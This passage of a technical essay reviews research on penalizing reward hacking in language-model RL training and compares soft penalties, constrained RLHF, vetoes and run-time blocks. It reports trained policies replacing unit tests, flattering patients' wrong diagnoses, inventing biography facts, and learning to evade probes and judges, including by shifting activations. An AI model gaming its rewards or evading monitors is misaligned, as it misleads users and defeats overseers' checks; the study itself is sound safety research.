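Wong and colleagues studied how large a penalty should be and how a developer should apply it. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO on three tasks with deliberate flaws in the reward:

- **Coding:** the policy writes a program that has to pass tests, but it can replace the tests with its own.
- **Medical chat:** the policy earns 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion.
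- **Biographies:** the reward depends on the number of facts, the share of them that are true and the quality of the writing, with double weight on the number of facts.

Each experiment was repeated with ten random seeds. The detector, either a probe or a larger language model acting as judge, gave one score to the whole response.

In the coding task, a correct program earns a reward of 3.0, plus 0.5 if it compiles. A wrong program that successfully replaces the tests earns the same 3.5. All ten runs learned to replace the tests when there was no detector, and most still did with a penalty of 3.0 for each flagged response.

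When the researchers tested the probe before training, it flagged 51% of hacks and about 10% of honest responses. They also report that honest attempts succeed about 35% of the time when hacking begins to increase rapidly, so these attempts earn an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.55 before penalties. The next table gives the average reward after penalties if these rates stay constant.

| Penalty per flagged response | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for an honest attempt |
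|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

On these figures, hacking yields more reward than honest work until the penalty reaches about 4.7. Below that, the policy can be penalized on half of its hacks and still get more reward than it would from honest work, without evading the detector. Wong and colleagues observed this with light or infrequent penalties, which did not reduce hacking.

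Larger penalties and more sensitive detectors reduced hacking but made evasion more likely. When the detector causes most of the difference between two scores, training mainly teaches the policy to lower the detector's output, which it can do by evading the detector as well as by doing honest work. The researchers measured how far the detector dominated the reward by dividing the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 updates.

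When a probe was the detector, the policy first settled on kinds of hacks that the probe already tended to miss. Later its internal activations also shifted so that the probe no longer responded to the hacks, even though the probe affected the policy only through a penalty. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, as Prasad and colleagues did, prevents only the shift in activations.

The form of the penalty also mattered. A thresholded penalty deducts a fixed amount when the detector's score exceeds a limit, while a graded penalty is proportional to the score. A graded penalty reflects the detector's uncertainty, but it deducts something from almost every response, including honest ones. With a graded penalty of up to 6.0, 40% of the runs collapsed into useless responses.

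For example, suppose a problem is so hard that none of the policy's 16 programs is correct. An honest program earns 0.5 for compiling, and the probe gives it a suspicion score of 0.3. The graded penalty is 1.8, which reduces its reward to −1.3. An empty response earns 0, so it gets the highest advantage in the group. If this happens often enough, the policy stops trying to solve the problem. With a suspicion threshold of 0.5, the honest program would avoid the penalty, keep its reward of 0.5 and beat the empty response.

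A strong penalty can also damage the detector without any visible change in behaviour. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the policy never took up hacking, but the probe initially flagged about 60% of its responses. Training gradually removed those false alarms by changing the policy's activations. The probe then detected only 48% of a separate set of known hacks, compared with 89% before training. If the policy had started hacking later, the probe would probably have missed many of the hacks.

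The pattern of a detector's errors mattered more than their number. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors that erred at random 10% or 30% of the time. These did at least as well as real detectors with the same or better accuracy, because the policy can't learn a pattern in random errors. The real detectors made systematic errors. A span-level penalty would reveal these in more detail, because the policy would learn which phrases the detector flags as well as which responses. Wong and colleagues didn't test whether this speeds up evasion, but the possibility is a serious reason to measure evasion in any comparison of penalty placements.

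A policy that learns to evade one detector can also evade others. Training a policy against one judge reduced that judge's accuracy on the policy's responses by 43%, and reduced the accuracy of three judges not used in training by 30 to 34%. An experimenter who measures quality with a different language model may therefore still miss some of the hacking. Hidden tests avoid this problem in the coding task, but for open-ended writing, people would need to check at least a sample of the responses.

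### Screening flagged responses

A developer can also use screening, which drops a flagged response from the training batch instead of penalizing it. The response then affects neither the group's average nor the update, apart from the KL penalty. With a probe, screening completely prevented the shift in activations, presumably because a dropped response can't teach the policy how to avoid a flag. The policy still learned hacks that the probe missed. With a judge as the detector, screening had no advantage over penalties.

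Wong and colleagues also tried screening with perfect labels, which dropped every hack from training. The model still learned to hack in four of the ten runs. The labels counted a response as a hack only if it successfully replaced the tests and its program was wrong. Failed attempts to replace the tests stayed in the batch, as did correct programs that replaced the tests unnecessarily. The correct programs earned the full reward, so training also reinforced the lines that replaced the tests, and screening gives no negative reward to discourage them.

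A local penalty suits cases where a model replaces the tests, because a detector could flag the lines that do this whether or not the rest of the program is correct. Penalizing only those lines would preserve the credit for a correct solution, while penalizing the whole response would discourage the solution too. However, most of the benefit would come from defining the fault as replacing the tests rather than as passing with a wrong answer, so a fair comparison would use that definition for both penalties.

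### Agreement with patients and invented facts

For the other two tasks, Wong and colleagues lowered the detector's threshold to catch more hacks, replaced some hard training problems with easier ones, screened with the probe, and used a more capable model as the judge. The easier problems help because honest attempts succeed more often. In the coding task, 60% of runs without a detector learned to hack on an easier set of problems, compared with all runs on the hard set.

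In medical chat, the original probe penalty didn't reduce how often the policy agreed with wrong suggestions. The improved version lowered that rate by 22.4 percentage points compared with training without a detector, to about the level of a policy trained without the flawed reward. However, the policy's score for correct medical answers fell by 1.2 points. The improved judge lowered the agreement rate by 23.2 points without a similar drop in that score.

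The probe in the improved version was inaccurate. On test data, it flagged 75% of the hacks but also 48% of the other responses. This is acceptable for screening, because discarding an honest response only reduces the training data. Penalizing the flagged responses instead would have discouraged almost half of the honest ones.

Results on the biography task were more mixed. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and accuracy is the share of claims that a Wikipedia article supports.

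| Training | Detail | Accuracy | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights in the reward | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Double weight on detail, no detector | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| With original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| With improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| With improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

Without a detector, the policy filled its biographies with invented dates, places and awards. The improved judge stopped this, although accuracy remained well below what training with equal weights achieved. The improved probe barely helped. It had caught 68% of hacks in earlier data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

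The researchers measured performance in this task by roughly the sum of the three columns. The policy that invented facts scored 1.46, and the one trained with the improved judge scored 1.25. Anyone studying placement who used this sum to measure quality would have concluded that the judge made the policy worse. Accuracy needs to be measured separately in this task because, when the columns are added, enough detail can offset almost any number of false claims.

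This task would suit the decisive experiment well because the invented facts are specific words with definite positions, and Wong and colleagues have published the training environments. Their probe was trained on the dataset of Obeso and colleagues, which marks individual names and dates, but the software combined the probe's readings into a single score per biography. An experimenter could use a detector that flags each invented fact, then apply the same total penalty either to those words or to the whole biography.

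### Partial credit and earlier hacking

Some researchers expect more detailed rewards to leave less room for hacking. Wong and colleagues tested one version of this idea in the coding task by giving credit for the share of tests a program passed, instead of only for passing all of them. About as many runs ended up hacking as with the all-or-nothing reward. Hacking took hold slightly later on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The final policies solved slightly more problems.

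The delay probably occurred because partial credit raised the average score in each group, which reduced the advantage of the first hacks. In two runs, partial credit also made the policy's responses grow until they reached the length limit. The partial credit went to the whole program rather than to individual lines, so this test isn't evidence about local rewards.

### The argument that whole-response rewards cause hacking

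Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that where reward is assigned within a response affects the risk of reward hacking. In ordinary PPO, if the value model's predictions are small compared with the final reward, nearly every token gets an advantage close to that reward, so training pushes them all in the same direction. A few words that strongly affect the reward model can then determine the update for the whole response. According to the paper, this increases the risk of over-optimisation, or pursuing a reward model's score past the point where it reflects quality.

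Whole-response rewards produce noisy updates when the value model is poor, but that doesn't establish that they make hacking more likely. If the reward model overrates "Okay", a reply that begins with "Okay" earns the same extra score however the software divides it among the tokens. More precise credit could even help the policy learn to begin replies with "Okay" sooner.

Chen and colleagues' own method divides the score in two steps. The software first deletes single words from each sentence and records how the reward model's score changes, which gives an estimate of how much each sentence matters. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. In practice, the advantage of token $t$ is

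$$A_t=A\,\big[(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t/\bar w)\big]$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the whole response, $w_t$ is the token's share, $\bar w$ is the average share, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the shares count (it isn't the $\lambda$ in PPO's advantage estimates). Clipping keeps the ratio within fixed limits.

The shares are never negative, so every token's advantage keeps the sign of the whole response's advantage. Suppose the rice answer has an advantage of +1.34, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the false promise gets a fifth of the average share. If the limits allow that ratio, its tokens get 1.34 × 0.6 = 0.80, which is still positive, so training makes the false promise more likely. The method changes the size of each token's update but keeps the shared direction, which is the problem according to the argument. A span-level penalty can reverse the direction for the faulty words.

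The main experiments trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, comparing ordinary PPO with versions that divided the reward by sentence, by token or by both. All used the same reward model, so the comparison is useful evidence about where to place a reward. Late in training, the full method earned more reward than ordinary PPO and had moved further from the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.0084 compared with 0.0052.

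Chen and colleagues take the higher reward and steady training as a sign that the method works. But a policy that is starting to hack also earns more reward as it moves away from the original model, which happened to the policies trained without penalties in Baldo and colleagues' experiments. In preference tests, GPT-4o-mini chose the method's responses in 53% of comparisons and ordinary PPO's in 36.5%, and rated the other 10.5% as ties, so the extra reward probably reflected some real improvement.

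These results still don't test the claim about reward hacking. The preference tests compare trained policies, so they can't show whether quality began to fall while the reward kept rising. The setup also has no known loophole, so it can't measure how often each version would exploit one. According to the paper, dividing up a reward can't correct a reward model that gives high scores to bad responses, and the method may pass those errors on to the tokens.

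### Which hacks a local penalty can reach

A local penalty is most promising when deleting the flagged words would remove the fault. Examples include an opening "Okay", an invented award in a biography, and the lines of a program that replace its tests. A goblin in an unsuitable metaphor is another, but a detector can identify goblins as overused only by examining many responses. Dynalize does this when it looks for habits across prompts, and its penalties could then apply to the words instead of the whole response.

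Other hacks include telltale phrases but don't depend on them. In medical chat, the hacking policy wrote phrases such as "You're absolutely right" more often, even though they didn't directly earn reward. Penalizing that phrase would make the reply less flattering but leave the wrong diagnosis in place. The policy also sometimes mentioned the correct diagnosis but presented it as less likely than the patient's suggestion. Correcting that reply means changing its overall conclusion, and the fault can't be detected without the physician's answer.

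The same is true of the stories about galaxies. A penalty on "galactic" might lead the policy to write "cosmic" instead and keep the same plot. Dynalize's penalties for fiction cover larger faults, such as conflicts that escalate to a cosmic scale, sceptics who change their minds at once and sentimental endings that go on too long. A judge may have to read most of a story to recognise these faults, so a local penalty would be almost the same as a whole-response one.

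Span-level penalties cannot target hacks that work by omission, such as leaving out a necessary warning, giving an empty answer or no longer attempting hard problems. Only the overall reward can discourage these. If it already favours such responses, a local penalty on what the policy writes will increase their advantage.

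## When a hard constraint should replace a soft penalty

Suppose someone asks how to clean a fridge, and the policy recommends mixing bleach with vinegar. That mixture gives off chlorine gas, and good advice about the shelves doesn't make up for it. With a soft penalty, a large enough gain elsewhere in the answer can outweigh the penalty for this recommendation. A hard constraint prevents this because no gain can outweigh it.

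### A soft penalty is a price

Suppose a violation adds $g$ to the overall reward, the detector catches it with probability $p$, and the penalty is $L$. The violation then pays whenever

$$g>pL$$

If the reward model scores a response higher with the bleach tip because the tip sounds thorough, $g$ might be 0.3. With a detector that catches the tip 40% of the time and a penalty of 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24, so including the tip still raises the policy's expected reward by 0.06. A penalty above 0.75 would make including the tip lower the expected reward. For a prompt where the tip adds 1.0, the penalty would have to exceed 2.5.

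If the overall reward never varies by more than 1 and the detector catches at least 40% of violations of every kind, any penalty above 2.5 ensures that every violation lowers the expected total reward. But many reward models have no fixed maximum, and a detector may almost never catch certain wordings. No penalty is large enough in these cases, and Wong and colleagues found that larger penalties made evasion more likely.

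A KL penalty, which keeps the policy near a reference model, limits what a soft penalty can achieve even with a perfect detector. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, give the standard formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, $r$ is the reward and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Take two responses that would earn the same reward, except that one contains a violation and loses $L$. Dividing one probability by the other cancels everything except the reference odds and a factor of $e^{-L/\beta}$. With $L=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 1 in 400. If the reference model's odds of the violation were 1 to 100, they are now about 1 to 40,000. A service that gives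 a million such answers a day would still produce about 25 violations a day.

Doubling the penalty to 1.2 lowers the odds to about 1 to 16 million, but no finite penalty brings them to zero. If the violation also adds $g$ to the reward and the detector catches a share $p$ of violations, the factor becomes $e^{(g-pL)/\beta}$. For the bleach tip this is $e^{0.6}$, or 1.8, so the penalized policy recommends the mixture more often than the reference model did.

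### Limits on average cost

A developer who doesn't know how large a penalty should be can set a limit instead. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness, both on human comparisons. The cost is positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. Training aims to maximize reward while keeping the policy's average cost at or below zero.

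During training, the software subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward. It raises $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a multimodal version, writes out the update:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k)$$

Here $J_C$ is a moving average of the cost, and $\alpha$ is a step size. If $\lambda$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the average cost is 0.5, the next $\lambda$ is about 1.05. A cap on pollution works similarly. The regulator fixes the quantity, and permit trading sets the price.

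The multiplier is therefore still a penalty per unit of cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "shadow price for harmfulness". The paper also shows that whenever the limit forces the policy to give up reward, the best policy's average cost equals the limit.

The budget can hide rare disasters. Suppose 99.9% of responses have a cost of −1 and the other 0.1% have a cost of +100. The average is

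$$0.999\times(-1)+0.001\times100\approx-0.9$$

which is comfortably below zero, although one response in a thousand is a disaster. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation", because harmless responses make up for harmful ones. They started one experiment with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make it safer.

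Their remedy replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(C,0)$ before averaging. A very safe response now counts as 0 instead of −10, so it can't offset unsafe ones. In the example above, the new average is 0.1, which breaks the limit. The average can't fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when every response is safe, so the multiplier never falls. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the number of unsafe responses per training batch fell. However, $\lambda$ is finite throughout training, so this method is still a soft penalty, though it applies only to unsafe responses. Du and colleagues state the same requirement that every response be safe, but they consider it hard to solve with neural networks and constrain the average instead.

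*Safe RLHF* assigns the cost at the last token of the response, so its experiments are evidence about the size of a penalty and how to set it, but not about where in the response to place it.

### What a fixed penalty above the limit guarantees

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, dispense with the changing multiplier. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

$$J_R(\theta)-\lambda\max\{0,\;J_C(\theta)\}$$

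where $J_R$ is the average reward, $J_C$ is now the average cost minus a limit $d$, and $\lambda$ is fixed. The cost comes from a classifier that gives each response a score between 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful).

The theorem in the CS-RLHF paper limits how far the policy can violate the constraint, while the abstract claims a guarantee that the policy satisfies it. According to the theorem, if no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size and $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best policy's average cost exceeds $d$ by at most $\epsilon$. The best policy under the penalty must score at least as well as the best policy that respects the limit, so its penalty can't be larger than the extra reward it earns. If rewards run from 0 to $R_{\max}$, the extra reward is at most $R_{\max}$, which gives the stated condition. But the theorem also allows negative rewards down to $-R_{\max}$. The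 extra reward can then reach $2R_{\max}$, so this argument needs a $\lambda$ twice as large.

With rewards from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.05 and $\epsilon=0.01$, the condition requires $\lambda=100$ and guarantees an average cost of at most 0.06. A policy could meet that guarantee with 6 fully harmful responses in every 100 if the others had a cost of 0. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety only on average, and they argue that a limit on every response would make training brittle. In practice they use a moderate $\lambda$ without calculating $R_{\max}$. The theorem also applies to the best possible policy, which training may not find.

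The penalty disappears when the average cost is below the limit. If the average cost is 0.04 and the limit is 0.05, one more harmful response incurs no penalty, whereas an ordinary soft penalty would still lower its reward.

People preferred CS-RLHF's responses in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers replaced both the detector and the form of the penalty, so this result can't show which change helped.

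### High-confidence limits and limits on the worst cases

A measured average can fall below the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this by testing the finished model. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training. It then trains a policy with an extra safety margin, has it answer the reserved prompts, and accepts it only if

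$$\bar c+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\le\tau$$

where $\bar c$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs of $m$ responses, $\tau$ is the limit, and $t$ is a standard statistical factor that grows as the developer demands more confidence. If the policy fails, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the earlier model.

The confidence applies only to the average. The policy with one disaster in a thousand has a standard deviation of about 3.2. With 4,000 test responses and 90% confidence, this adds a margin of about 0.06 to the average of −0.9, so the policy passes easily even though the test set would probably contain about four disasters.

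The guarantee also requires users' prompts to resemble the test prompts, so it no longer holds if people invent new ways to draw out harmful answers. It also covers only harm that the cost model detects.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an allowed failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model, though a true failure rate of almost 10% is still compatible with that result. In another experiment with five increasingly strict limits, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but each result came from a single run.

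*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. We can picture this by sorting 1,000 responses from the new policy and 1,000 from the reference policy into separate lists by cost, then comparing the lists rank by rank. The new policy is safer in the strict sense, called first-order stochastic dominance, if its cost is no higher at any rank. A single disastrous response from the new policy would violate this requirement if the reference policy had none.

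Training uses a looser measure, however. The software averages the improvement over all ranks, counting ranks where the new policy has a higher cost as zero. If every response from the reference policy has a cost of 0, the policy with one disaster in a thousand improves by 1 at 999 ranks and scores 0.999. Its ordinary average improvement would be only 0.9, so the training measure penalizes the disaster even less. Chittepu and colleagues say that a good score alone doesn't certify dominance.

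A constraint can give more weight to the highest costs by limiting the average cost of only the worst responses. If the worst 1% of 1,000 responses consists of nine with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +100, their average cost is 9.1, so a limit of zero would reject the policy. However, rare high-cost responses are hard to find during training. If they make up 0.1% of responses, a batch of 256 contains none about 77% of the time, leaving nothing to penalize.

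### A veto with graded penalties below it

OpenAI used another approach in training GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each response to a safety-related prompt the reward

$$r=h\cdot s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both from 0 to 1. A fully compliant response has $s=1$, a severe or definite violation has $s=0$, and borderline or minor violations fall in between. A severe violation therefore earns nothing however helpful the response is, so the zero works as a veto.

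A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. The table gives possible scores for four answers to a risky question.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial instructions, borderline | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Safe overview with alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
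| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The low reward for a bare refusal matters. When the Qwen team rewarded safety alone, their model refused nearly everything.

A veto in the reward still works only as well as its detector. If the safety score catches the full instructions 40% of the time and otherwise gives them a score of 1, they earn 0.6 on average, the same as the safe overview. With a lower catch rate, the policy would learn to give the instructions. The veto can remove at most the whole reward, whereas a separate penalty could be larger.

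Yuan and colleagues illustrate the change with a question about the battery, wires and current needed to set off a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's earlier o3 model, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, answered in full, but it refused when the same request was worded slightly more bluntly. GPT-5 withheld the specifications, pointed to fireworks standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

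The researchers also trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one with the new method, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method made answers safer when a request could serve good or bad purposes, and left safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests. On malicious requests, the new method's safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

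People who compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour found similar differences. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's, and the share of clearly unsafe answers fell by a third. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two matched models were equally safe, but the new one was more helpful by about half a point. GPT-5 and o3 differed more on these prompts. A grading model judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the matched pair is better evidence.

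Even the matched pair doesn't isolate the effect of the reward formula, because the new method also changed the examples that the model imitated before reinforcement. No run subtracted a penalty instead of multiplying by $s$. The 90% figure still shows that a veto during training leaves many violations, since people rated one answer in ten unsafe or borderline unsafe.

The reward applies to the complete response, but a developer could also apply a veto to a span. If an answer has an advantage of +1.34 and a local penalty subtracts 0.6 from the advantage of the flagged words, their credit is still +0.74, so the update makes them more likely. A local veto would set the credit of those words to −1, however good the rest of the answer is. The good advice about the shelves would keep its credit, but the detector would still have to flag the bleach tip.

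### Blocking at run time

Training alone can't reduce the probability of a violation to zero, but a program outside the model can block violations. Engineers who apply reinforcement learning to robots and other machines have used such programs for years. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) describes safety filters and shields that check each proposed action and replace it if it is unsafe. In one design, a learned controller proposes a movement and a second program turns it into a safe one.

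For a language model, the filter might withhold an answer or block a tool call, but it works only if it can detect the violation in time. Limiting the model's permissions is safer because no detector has to infer what the agent intended. For example, an agent can't delete a company's live database if it doesn't have the password.

A hard filter can leave the system stuck when no action is permitted, which Kushwaha and Biron list as an open problem. For example, an agent that has to free disk space but isn't allowed to delete files needs another permitted action, such as asking a person. Blocking alone also doesn't teach the policy anything. With DeLoop's blocker, the agent proposed repeated calls about as often as before.

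The filter should use a different detector from the one used in training, because a policy trained against a detector mostly keeps the violations that detector misses. Running the same detector again would catch few of them. If training lowers the rate of violations to 1 in 40,000 and an independent filter misses 10% of those, users see 1 in 400,000.

Some run-time methods still use soft penalties. LARA, by Chittepu and colleagues, can sample several answers, subtract $\lambda$ times each answer's cost from its reward, and return the answer with the highest score. With $\lambda=0.5$, an unsafe answer with reward 3 and cost 2 scores 2.0 and beats a safe answer with reward 1.5 and cost −0.5, which scores 1.75. A hard constraint would discard the unsafe answer before comparing rewards.

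### What hard limits cost

Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a violation, and the detector catches 95% of violations but also flags 1% of clean responses. Among 100,000 responses, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 999, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. A small penalty would slightly reduce the reward for the wrongly flagged responses, but a veto would remove it entirely.

False alarms do the most damage when they are concentrated in particular topics. Pandit and colleagues show two examples from Safe RLHF's cost model. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, the cost model rated an answer that recommended calling a locksmith as unsafe, with a score of 0.80. It also gave a score of 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues attribute such errors to sensitivity to keywords and to training on comparisons,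 where one of two harmless answers always has to count as the more harmful.

A policy can learn to refuse because of the detector's false positives. Suppose a sound answer about locks earns a reward of 0.8, a polite refusal earns 0.6, and the detector wrongly flags 30% of the sound answers. If a veto sets the reward for flagged answers to zero, answering earns 0.56 on average, which is less than refusing earns. If a flag instead subtracts 0.2, answering earns 0.74 on average, so the policy does better by answering.

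*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses. When the model refuses a harmless request by mistake, the user gets a more helpful response than a curt refusal, but still doesn't get the answer.

Under GRPO, a veto can also stop learning, because the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns 0. With groups of eight, 43% of groups earn all zeros when the policy breaks the rule in 90% of its answers, and 92% do when it breaks the rule in 99%.

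The first answer to pass the veto then has too much influence. If seven answers score 0 and the eighth is a bare refusal that scores 0.1, normalisation gives the refusal an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give an excellent safe answer that scored 1.0. The policy may settle on refusing before it ever writes a good safe answer.

Training the policy to imitate safe answers before reinforcement learning, as Yuan and colleagues did, makes such groups rarer. Graded safety scores also help, because they steer the policy toward minor violations over severe ones until it can avoid both.

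### Choosing between a price and a limit

A soft penalty makes sense when a benefit elsewhere can compensate for the fault. For example, a clear explanation may be worth a repeated paragraph, which the reader can skip. The first reason to use a hard constraint instead is irreversible harm, such as an agent publishing a private address, which nobody can undo.

The choice also depends on how often the developer can tolerate a violation. If a service gives ten million answers a day and the developer can accept one violation a week, the rate can be at most 1 in 70 million. The developer can't confirm such a low rate by testing. Even showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million test responses without a violation. When harm must be this rare, the developer needs a run-time block or limited permissions as well as training.

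How precise the detector has to be depends on the cost of each error. Let $q$ be the share of flags that are correct, $H$ the harm that a block prevents and $F$ the cost of blocking something harmless. Blocking flagged responses is worthwhile when

$$qH>(1-q)F$$

With the detector above, $q$ is 9%, so $H$ has to be more than about ten times $F$. Deleting a live database easily meets this condition if a false alarm only means a person has to press a button to approve the action, but using the word "guaranteed" rarely does.

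A hard rule works best when the fault doesn't depend on context. A ban on mentioning bleach and vinegar together would also block warnings not to mix them. A call that deletes a database is easier to judge, though the program must still check whether the database is live or a test copy.

The case for a hard constraint is strongest when nobody can justify a particular penalty size. To set a soft penalty for the bleach tip, the developer has to decide how much helpfulness is worth one poisoned user. A penalty that is large enough on most training prompts may also be too small on the few where the violation earns the most reward.

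One argument for graded penalties is that most faults vary in severity. A veto penalizes all violations equally, so it doesn't train the policy to make them less severe. Yuan and colleagues report that their new models' failures were less severe as well as less frequent. A graded penalty should have this effect, but they didn't test a pure veto for comparison.

A single grade can also mix how severe a violation is with how certain it is. Yuan and colleagues give $s=0$ to violations that are severe or definite, so a trivial but certain breach could in principle score as badly as a dangerous one. Wong and colleagues based their graded penalties only on the detector's confidence. Separate scores for severity and confidence would let the developer reserve the veto for responses that score high on both.

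The table applies these criteria to several faults. It is a judgement, since no experiment has compared all these treatments.

| Fault | Can someone undo the harm? | Can a detector judge it reliably? | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated paragraph | Yes | Usually | Small local penalty |
| "Guaranteed" in a claim that is probably true | Usually | Only with evidence and context | Graded penalty or a reward for calibration |
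| Wrong dose of a medicine | Not always | Only with a reliable source | Large penalty, with credit for declining when unsure |
| Insecure line of code | Until someone runs it | For some flaws | Local penalty, then a security check before release |
| Command that deletes a live database | Often not | Yes, if the program knows which database it is | Limited permissions, or a block until a person approves |
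| Working instructions for a biological weapon | No | Partly | Veto in training and a separate block at run time |
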